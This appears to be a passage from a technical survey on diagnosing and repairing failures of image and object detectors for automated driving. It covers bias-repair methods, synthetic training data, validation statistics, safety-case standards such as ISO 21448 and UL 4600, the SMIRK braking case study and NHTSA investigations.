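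Balanced here means equal numbers of images from each group. If the available X-rays include 160 collapsed lungs with a tube, 40 without one, 20 healthy lungs with a tube and 780 without one, the engineer takes 20 from each group. The tube then no longer predicts the diagnosis. But the smallest group limits the data to 80 images. The method also cannot help if the earlier layers discard the information that the last one needs.

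LADDER, Ghosh and colleagues' method, doesn't need people to label the groups, because it already scores how well an image fits a sentence such as "chest tube present". For each suspected property, it builds a balanced set from held-out images and trains a separate last layer on that set. It then sends each new image to the layer whose property the image matches best. This routing is somewhat odd, because the images the model gets wrong are the ones without the property, and those may go to a layer trained for a different property.

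The usual measure of such repairs is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. The table compares ordinary training with GroupDRO, last-layer retraining with known groups, and LADDER:

| Data set | Ordinary | GroupDRO | Last layer, known groups | LADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 87.1% | 88.2% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 62.2% | 88.1% | 87.1% | 88.9% |
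| NIH chest X-rays | 60.3% | 71.1% | 70.5% | 76.2% |
| RSNA mammograms | 69.8% | 72.3% | 71.2% | 76.4% |
| VinDr mammograms | 45.6% | 67.1% | 68.1% | 82.5% |

Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the CelebA task is to recognise blond hair. For the medical images, the "worst group" contains only ill patients without the telltale property, such as patients with a collapsed lung but no chest tube. A classifier can raise its accuracy on this group just by labelling more images abnormal, so an engineer should also check how many false alarms the repaired classifier raises.

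*GH-ESD* repeated the test on Waterbirds and CelebA, with ten runs for each method. It retrained the last layer on the images that fitted its descriptions best and worst. This gave a worst-group accuracy of 90.4% on Waterbirds, compared with 89.8% for Domino and 89.6% for LADDER. On CelebA it gave 88.2%, compared with 87.8% for LADDER and 82.7% for Domino. The leads over the second-best method, 0.6 and 0.4 points, are within the variation between runs. LADDER's own paper also reports higher scores for LADDER on both data sets than *GH-ESD* reports for its method.

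### Generated training images

Since 2025, researchers have often used generative models to supply the missing examples. *SafeFix* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repaired image classifiers by editing real training photographs. For a lipstick classifier, it gave faces red hair, brown skin and a sad expression, a combination of three of the classifier's weak spots, while preserving the outlines and the lipstick label. A VLM then checked the edited properties and the label, and 70% to 80% of the images passed.

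Adding 1,000 of these images to 80,000 real ones raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 90.7% to 91.7%. The number of rare groups on which it did noticeably worse fell from ten to four. However, Xu and colleagues used the same validation images to find the groups and to rescore them, so some of that drop may be due to chance. On a second task, accuracy for pink objects rose from 69.90% to 74.76%. These percentages fit a group of 103 images, in which case the repaired classifier got five more right.

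Their most useful experiment compared a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. Yellow and red hair were both rare in the lipstick data, but a CLIP-based classifier performed poorly only on yellow hair. Rarity alone was a poor reason to add images, since adding yellow-haired faces raised accuracy on yellow hair by 5.14%, while adding red-haired faces lowered accuracy on red hair by 0.81%.

The evidence for detectors is mixed. *DualDiff+* (2025) finds failures of a 3D object detector on nuScenes, retrieves similar scenes and generates new versions of them with varied captions. It compares this with generating from randomly chosen scenes, a control missing from the 2018 collage experiments. With 10% more training data, targeting failures raised mean average precision over that control by 1.7% with one image generator and 2.06% with another. These gains look much smaller than those of Dreossi and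 colleagues, who measured theirs only on failures. *DualDiff+* also identifies the failures on its evaluation set, which can make the final score too favourable if it is measured on the same set.

*DriveDreamer-RSI* (2026) reduces this risk. It ranks validation scenes by how badly a driving detector does on them, then finds training scenes with a similar layout and camera movement and edits only those. The validation scenes still determine which weaknesses the new data address, so testing on a third set that played no part in the repair gives a fairer result.

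Another approach uses generated images only to diagnose failures and real photographs to repair the model. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) tested three vehicle detectors, each trained separately on three sets of aerial photographs, on synthetic scenes. It then added real photographs of the scene types where the detectors did worst to the training data. Average precision at an IoU of 0.5 improved in eight of the nine cases, by up to 13%. This approach avoids training on a generator's mistakes, but the baseline was the original training data alone, so part of the gain may come from having more photographs rather than from choosing those scene types.

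Two other papers from 2026 are less encouraging. *Synthetic Augmentation for Data-Scarce Object Detection* (2026) added different amounts of generated images to six data sets and found no general improvement on held-out images. Filtering the images did not consistently help either, and standard measures of image quality did not reliably predict which images would improve a detector.

*Concentration, Not Uncertainty* (2026) concludes that targeted synthetic data do not help models find camouflaged objects. It groups real images by similarity and gives more generated images to the groups on which the model is least confident. Its controls keep the same quotas but assign them differently. Suppose three groups receive 600, 300 and 100 images. One control shuffles these numbers among the groups, another reverses their order, and a third assigns them by the model's true errors. If the shuffled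 version works as well as the original, the diagnosis has added nothing. This test is easy to set up and would suit most of the repairs described above.

### How a repair can fail

A model trained on generated images can learn to recognise traces of the generator instead of the object. If every added picture shows a bicycle behind a person, and the generator leaves a faint blur around the bicycle, the detector can lower its training loss by treating the blur as a sign of a bicycle, without improving on real photographs. Generating the same street scenes without bicycles removes this shortcut. The added images also need to vary, since Fremont and colleagues made their detector worse by retraining it on altered copies of one misread image.

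Generated images may also have wrong labels. The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes generated scenes in which the pedestrians did not match the conditions the researchers had specified. Training on such an image can teach the detector to draw a box where nobody is standing.

Even correct new data can harm other slices. Ghosh and colleagues argue that methods aimed at the worst group, including GroupDRO, tend to increase errors in other groups. Keeping the original images in the training set limits this harm but does not always prevent it, as the third round of the collage experiment shows.

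The hardest problem to notice is a description that names something associated with the cause instead of the cause itself. Suppose a detector misses 45% of cars in dim light and 5% in bright light, whether or not they are in a tunnel. If seven in eight tunnel scenes are dim, it misses 40% of cars in tunnels, and "cars in tunnels" looks like a good description. An engineer who adds tunnel images may teach the detector to find cars in dim tunnels. The detector will then do well on new tunnel images, but it may still miss 45% of cars on unlit roads at dusk. The engineer would find this out only by testing dim scenes outside tunnels and bright scenes inside them.

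### Checking a repair

The following procedure covers these problems:

1. Set aside the test scenes before creating any new training data. Split the data by source, so that near-duplicates and edited versions of a scene stay on the same side. *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that reads text in images, describes this kind of split.
2. Prepare one test set inside the description, one near it and one outside it. For the near set, change one condition at a time, such as the light or the place. Choose scenes without looking at whether the old model fails on them, and include real photographs in each set.
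3. Train the repaired model several times from different random starts. Train control models with the same settings on an equal number of random new images, and on images chosen with shuffled quotas.
4. For each test scene, compare the old and the repaired model. Count the failures that the repair fixed and the new ones it caused.
5. Test the repaired model on failures from all earlier rounds, then search for new ones.

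Engineers should also run the final test on scenes they did not use to adjust the repair. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) repeatedly generates scenes in which a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle. After every round, it uses the failure rates on a fixed development set to choose which version of the driving model to keep and which scenes to generate next. Such a set is useful for guiding the repair, but its scores come to overstate how well the repair worked because they were used to make these choices.

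The results of step 4 might look like this for a detector that misses hidden bicycles:

| Test scenes | Number | Missed before | Missed after | Fixed | Newly missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the description | 400 | 160 | 80 | 95 | 15 |
| Near it | 400 | 60 | 56 | 22 | 18 |
| Outside it | 2,000 | 100 | 118 | 30 | 48 |

McNemar's test uses only the scenes on which the two models differ:

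$$z = \frac{\text{fixed} - \text{newly missed}}{\sqrt{\text{fixed} + \text{newly missed}}}$$

A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level, and $z$ is 7.6 inside the description, 0.6 near it and −2.0 outside it. The repair halved the miss rate inside the description but raised it outside. Before the repair, the near scenes had three times the miss rate of the outside scenes, and they barely improved, which suggests that the description was too narrow or named the wrong cause.

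Whether the repair is worthwhile depends on how common the scenes are. If 2% of the bicycles the vehicle encounters are inside the description, 8% near it and 90% outside, the overall miss rate rises from 6.5% to 6.8%. An engineer might still accept the repair if the hidden bicycles are the ones the vehicle is likely to hit. Otherwise, mixing in more ordinary images or reducing the weight on the hidden bicycles may preserve most of the gain with less harm.

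### When retraining is not enough

Some failures remain after retraining, for example because the object covers too few pixels. The vehicle can then avoid the conditions in which the model fails or rely on another sensor, but it has to recognise those conditions without using the model. A light sensor can detect darkness, and radar can measure that a car is closer than 9 m. When no such sensor can detect the condition, the restriction may have to be much broader than the failure. For example, the vehicle would have to slow down near every pedestrian in case the model has missed a bicycle behind one.

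Another approach corrects the model's output while the vehicle is driving. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) adds a module that uses each perception output to calculate a set of states the vehicle could really be in. The vehicle finished all 54 simulated driving scenarios safely with perfect perception, but only nine with the real perception model. With the module, those nine stayed safe and 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios became safe. In the other 12, the vehicle's true state was at some point outside the calculated set, so the module's safety guarantee did not apply.

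## Using failure descriptions in a safety case

Retraining and restrictions rarely remove a failure completely, so the developer has to argue in a safety case that the remaining risk is acceptable. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes a safety case as a structured set of claims, argument and supporting evidence.

For example, the top claim might be that a car stops at every stop sign on the roads where it is meant to drive. This claim depends on narrower ones about the detector, the brakes and the test data, each supported by evidence such as a test report. If the detector misses signs in fog, one of the narrower claims is false. The developer then has to change the system, the claim or the conditions under which the claim holds.

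### One failure in four parts of the argument

Suppose a detector in dense fog fails to recognise 40% of stop signs until the car is 40 m away. The safety case can include this failure as a triggering condition, a limit on the ODD, a data requirement and a condition to monitor.

To serve as a triggering condition, the description has to explain how fog leads to harm. A car at 20 m/s that brakes comfortably at 3 m/s² needs 67 m to stop, so recognising the sign at 40 m is too late. At 15 m/s it needs only 37.5 m, so it can still stop in time. The triggering condition is therefore dense fog and a speed above about 15 m/s.

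The developer can exclude dense fog from the ODD or allow driving in it only at speeds up to 15 m/s. The speed limit keeps the car usable in more weather. But fog can form during a drive, so either restriction works only if the car detects the fog.

In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) illustrate the data requirement with a stop-sign detector. They list six features, including fog, which has four levels, and require images for every viable combination of feature values. They collect separate verification images that concentrate on hard cases, such as a partly covered sign in fog and low light. A further test adds artificial fog until the detector no longer meets its requirement. In their illustrative plot, this happens at 0.5 on an artificial scale, which a developer would have to convert into metres of visibility to compare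 with real fog.

The car needs a separate measurement of visibility to monitor the condition. Paterson and colleagues distinguish this online monitoring from offline monitoring, which checks whether the original assumptions still hold. If the developer assumed cars meet 0.5% of their stop signs in dense fog but fleet records show 2%, the risk from fog is four times the estimate, even though the detector has not changed.

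### ISO 21448 and the unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that occur when nothing has broken but the specification is incomplete or the system doesn't perform well enough. It excludes cybersecurity threats and faults covered by the older ISO 26262. The standard therefore applies to a detector that misses signs in fog, but not to an attack that alters the detector's input pixels.

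The standard divides scenarios into four areas:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | dense fog above 15 m/s, after the tests above | a condition that nobody has thought to test |
| Not hazardous | clear weather, tested without failures | a rare condition that the system would handle |

A search for failures turns unknown scenarios into known ones. A repair then makes a known hazardous scenario harmless, or an ODD limit keeps the car out of it. The developer tests the known hazardous scenarios directly, but can only estimate how likely the car is to meet an unknown one. If the risk from either kind of scenario is too high, the developer has to modify the system and repeat the analysis. The work continues after the sale, since the ISO standard also includes a chapter on observing the system in operation.

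The 2022 edition is still current. ISO has marked it for revision and registered a second edition, which is at the early stage of a new project.

### Standards for learned components

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024, deals with the AI elements in a vehicle and covers the risks from wrong or inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. It also describes properties of AI systems that a developer can use to support a safety claim, but it does not go into particular methods such as deep neural networks. The contents list of ISO's August 2024 draft includes chapters on data and on architectural and development measures. According to the Serbian standards institute, ISO moved the document to the "to be revised" stage in February 2026.

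UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, is a standard for the safety case itself. The third edition (2023) is the latest on sale. The standard assumes that nobody supervises the vehicle, so it suits a driverless taxi better than a system that assists a driver. UL describes the standard's lists of topics to consider as non-exhaustive and its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, so a developer could meet every requirement and still have an incomplete safety case.

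AMLAS, a method from the University of York, gives more detailed steps for a learned component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, published the first version, and the 2025 paper by Paterson and colleagues describes a revised one. It has six stages:

1. Define what the component does, where it operates and which safety requirements apply to it.
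2. Turn these into requirements on the model's performance and its robustness to changing conditions.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and record the reasons for each design decision.
5. Test the model on data that its developers have not used.
6. Install it in the vehicle, test it there and monitor it.

Each stage produces documents that become evidence in the safety case. In the stop-sign example, stage 1 requires correct detection in 95% of frames with a sign within 80 m, false detections in fewer than 1% of frames, and positions accurate to 1.2 m. Stage 2 replaces these with a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This is a weak point, because a single average can be high even when one of the three results is poor. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that the developer has to show that the threshold meets all three requirements, and they list the choice of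 precise metrics as an open question.

### A published safety case for pedestrian braking

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned part of SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. It follows the 2021 version of AMLAS and a draft of ISO 21448. When the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a YOLOv5 detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A monitor then compares the detected object with the training data, and the car brakes if the object is similar enough. The monitor is meant to prevent "ghost braking", in which the car brakes for something that is not a pedestrian.

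The ODD is deliberately limited to single-lane country roads in clear daytime weather, with a speed limit of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line. The simulator had eight suitable pedestrian figures. Borg and colleagues used three for training and two for internal tests, and kept a businesswoman, a boy and a male construction worker for the final verification. Engineers who had not developed the detector ran that verification.

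| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False boxes per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements. In the last row, however, they compare the result with a limit of 3%, while their specification allows failure in at most 1% of sequences. Under the specified limits, the detector draws too many false boxes without the monitor, and with it, repeatedly misses pedestrians in too many sequences.

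They also report results for nine slices chosen in advance for technical or ethical reasons. The table shows six of them:

| Slice | Images | Missed by detector alone | Missed with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 208,884 | 4,255 | 7,017 |
| Within 50 m | 92,028 | 165 | 2,927 |
| Occluded | 1,031 | 165 | 226 |
| Male (the construction worker) | 69,292 | 54 | 2,600 |
| Female (the businesswoman) | 69,291 | 74 | 87 |
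| Child | 69,301 | 4,126 | 4,329 |

Most of the missed children were more than 80 m away, outside the range of the requirements. "Occluded" here means cut off by the edge of the image, so the result gives no information about pedestrians behind parked cars, a case this ODD excludes anyway.

The monitor added 2,762 misses, all within 50 m, and 2,546 of them were images of the construction worker. The three figures appear in almost equal numbers of images, so about 29,000 images should show him within 50 m. This puts his miss rate at nearly 9%, above the 7% limit, although the rate for all three figures together is 3.2%. None of the training figures is a construction worker, which may be why the monitor rejects him. SMIRK keeps ignoring an object once the monitor has rejected it, so one wrong rejection can do more harm than one missed image.

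The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image differs from the training data. The monitor was so unreliable at close range that Borg and colleagues switched it off for objects within 10 m. They had first given it the whole camera image, which looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog but did not separate pedestrians from cones and other shapes. Monitors for the ODD and for individual objects may need different inputs.

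Tested as a complete system, SMIRK started braking in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, four of which involved the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 m away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 m/s and hit the pedestrian at 15.99 m/s. Immediate braking at 8 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to about 3 m/s. The detector recognised the pedestrian in the first image it had to check, so something other than a missed detection must have delayed the braking.

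Borg and colleagues admit several gaps. They did not analyse how the safety case would carry over to a real vehicle. Nothing appears in the simulated scenes unless someone scripts it, so the scenes contained very few kinds of object that the detector should ignore. All pedestrians had the same radar signature, and all other objects had a simple spherical one. More realistic signatures might have changed the results. SMIRK is still a valuable example because its code, data and argument are public, which makes it possible to find problems such as the construction worker's miss rate.

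### What a run of passed tests proves

If a system fails with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent tests, the chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that is still compatible with a clean run at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be 1%. With one failure in 300 tests, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%. If the developer repairs that failure, the count has to start again with new tests, because the repaired system may behave differently on the old tests.

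SMIRK's 25 successful braking responses would give an upper bound of 11% on the failure rate only if the scenarios were a random sample of those the system meets in use. Nearly all of the 208,884 verification images come from 1,848 simulated walks by three figures, and neighbouring frames are almost identical, so the number of independent tests is much closer to 1,848 than to 208,884. For questions about clothing or body shape, it is closer to three.

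### Adding up the risk

The overall failure rate is the sum over all scenarios of the exposure $e_i$, the share of use that falls in scenario $i$, times the failure rate $f_i$ there:

$$r = \sum_i e_i f_i$$

If the car meets 0.5% of its stop signs in dense fog and recognises 40% of these too late, fog adds 0.005 × 0.40, or 0.2 percentage points, to the overall failure rate. If the failure rate is 1% in all other conditions, the total is about 1.2%, and fog accounts for a sixth of it.

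The formula also shows where to test. Among 300 randomly chosen signs, only one or two would be in dense fog, and there is a 22% chance that none would be. A failure description identifies fog as a scenario that needs its own sample. If the developer runs 300 tests in fog after a repair and sees no failure, the upper bound on the failure rate in fog is 1%, and fog adds at most 0.005 percentage points to the total.

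A monitor reduces the contribution in the same way. If it flags 90% of dense fog and the car slows down in time, 0.02 of the 0.2 points remain, assuming the detector does no worse in the fog that the monitor misses. The sum also weights all failures equally, so the developer has to consider severity separately.

### Why an unsuccessful search proves little

The $3/n$ bound, like a measured failure rate, depends on how the scenes were sampled, so it does not apply to a guided search. If the search concentrates on distant cars at night and runs 10,000 scenes there without a failure, the result gives almost no evidence about close cars at noon.

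Coverage measures show which parts of the ODD the tests reached. Paterson and colleagues list six features, three with four values each and three with three, which gives 1,728 combinations. One test in each would give full coverage, but a combination that passes its single test could still have a failure rate of up to 95%. Bounding the rate at 1% in every combination would take about 518,000 tests.

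Developers often cover every pair of feature values instead of every combination, as Borg and colleagues intended to do for SMIRK. Their six features have 2,430 combinations, and they report that 25 scenarios cover all pairs. That is impossible, because six pedestrian figures and five walking directions already form 30 pairs. The published list contains 21 of these. Only one scenario has a pedestrian moving straight towards the car, and it is the one that ended in a collision at almost full speed. Counting the pairs takes a few minutes and would have revealed the missing ones.

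Coverage also depends on the list of features. If nobody lists stickers on stop signs, the tests can cover every listed combination without including a sign with a sticker. Recordings from the road can provide a rough estimate of how often new combinations will appear. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of combinations seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 10,000 recorded stop signs include 40 combinations that occurred only once, about 0.4% of future signs will have a combination that the records lack. If the detector failed on all of them, they would add 0.4 percentage points to its failure rate, twice as much as fog. But the estimate counts only differences that someone has noted in the records, so it cannot reveal the stickers.

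### Whether longer searches measure assurance

Dreossi and colleagues repeated their searches and treated the increase in search time as an informal measure of assurance. This has some merit because a random sampler needs more scenes to find a failure as the failure rate falls.

Hours are a poor unit, however, because they also depend on the computer and the search method. Other engineers could calculate a bound if they had the number of scenes and the distribution the scenes came from. Retraining also removes the failures that a particular search is good at finding, so the search can take longer and longer even though failures it rarely reaches remain. To check for this, the developer can run a different search method, or plant known failures and count how many the search finds.

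Two independent searches can also be used to estimate how many kinds of failure both missed. Borg and colleagues used this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how much work remained after inspecting their documents. Suppose one search finds 30 kinds of failure and another finds 20, with 12 in common. The second search found 12 of the first search's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all kinds, there are 50 in total. Together the searches found 38, so about 12 remain. The true number is probably higher, because kinds that are hard to find with one search tend to be hard to find with the other. For a safety case, this estimate is still more informative than the time spent searching, because later discoveries can contradict it.

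### Defects that regulators describe as scenarios

US regulators also describe suspected defects by the scenario in which they occur. In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Tesla cars after four crashes with the company's Full Self-Driving system in use. In each crash, the car had entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. In one, the car killed a pedestrian. NHTSA set out to examine whether the system could detect such conditions and respond appropriately. In a safety case, reduced visibility would be a triggering condition, and the part of the system that detects it would be the monitor.

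In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo after one of its driverless taxis drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles that December to correct the software. The scenario is easy to describe and test, but it does not identify the faulty component. The taxi might have failed to recognise the stop arm, or recognised it and planned the wrong manoeuvre. Encounters with stopped school buses are also so rare that even a high failure rate in them would barely change the overall failure rate, but the possible harm to a child makes this one of the scenarios to test first.
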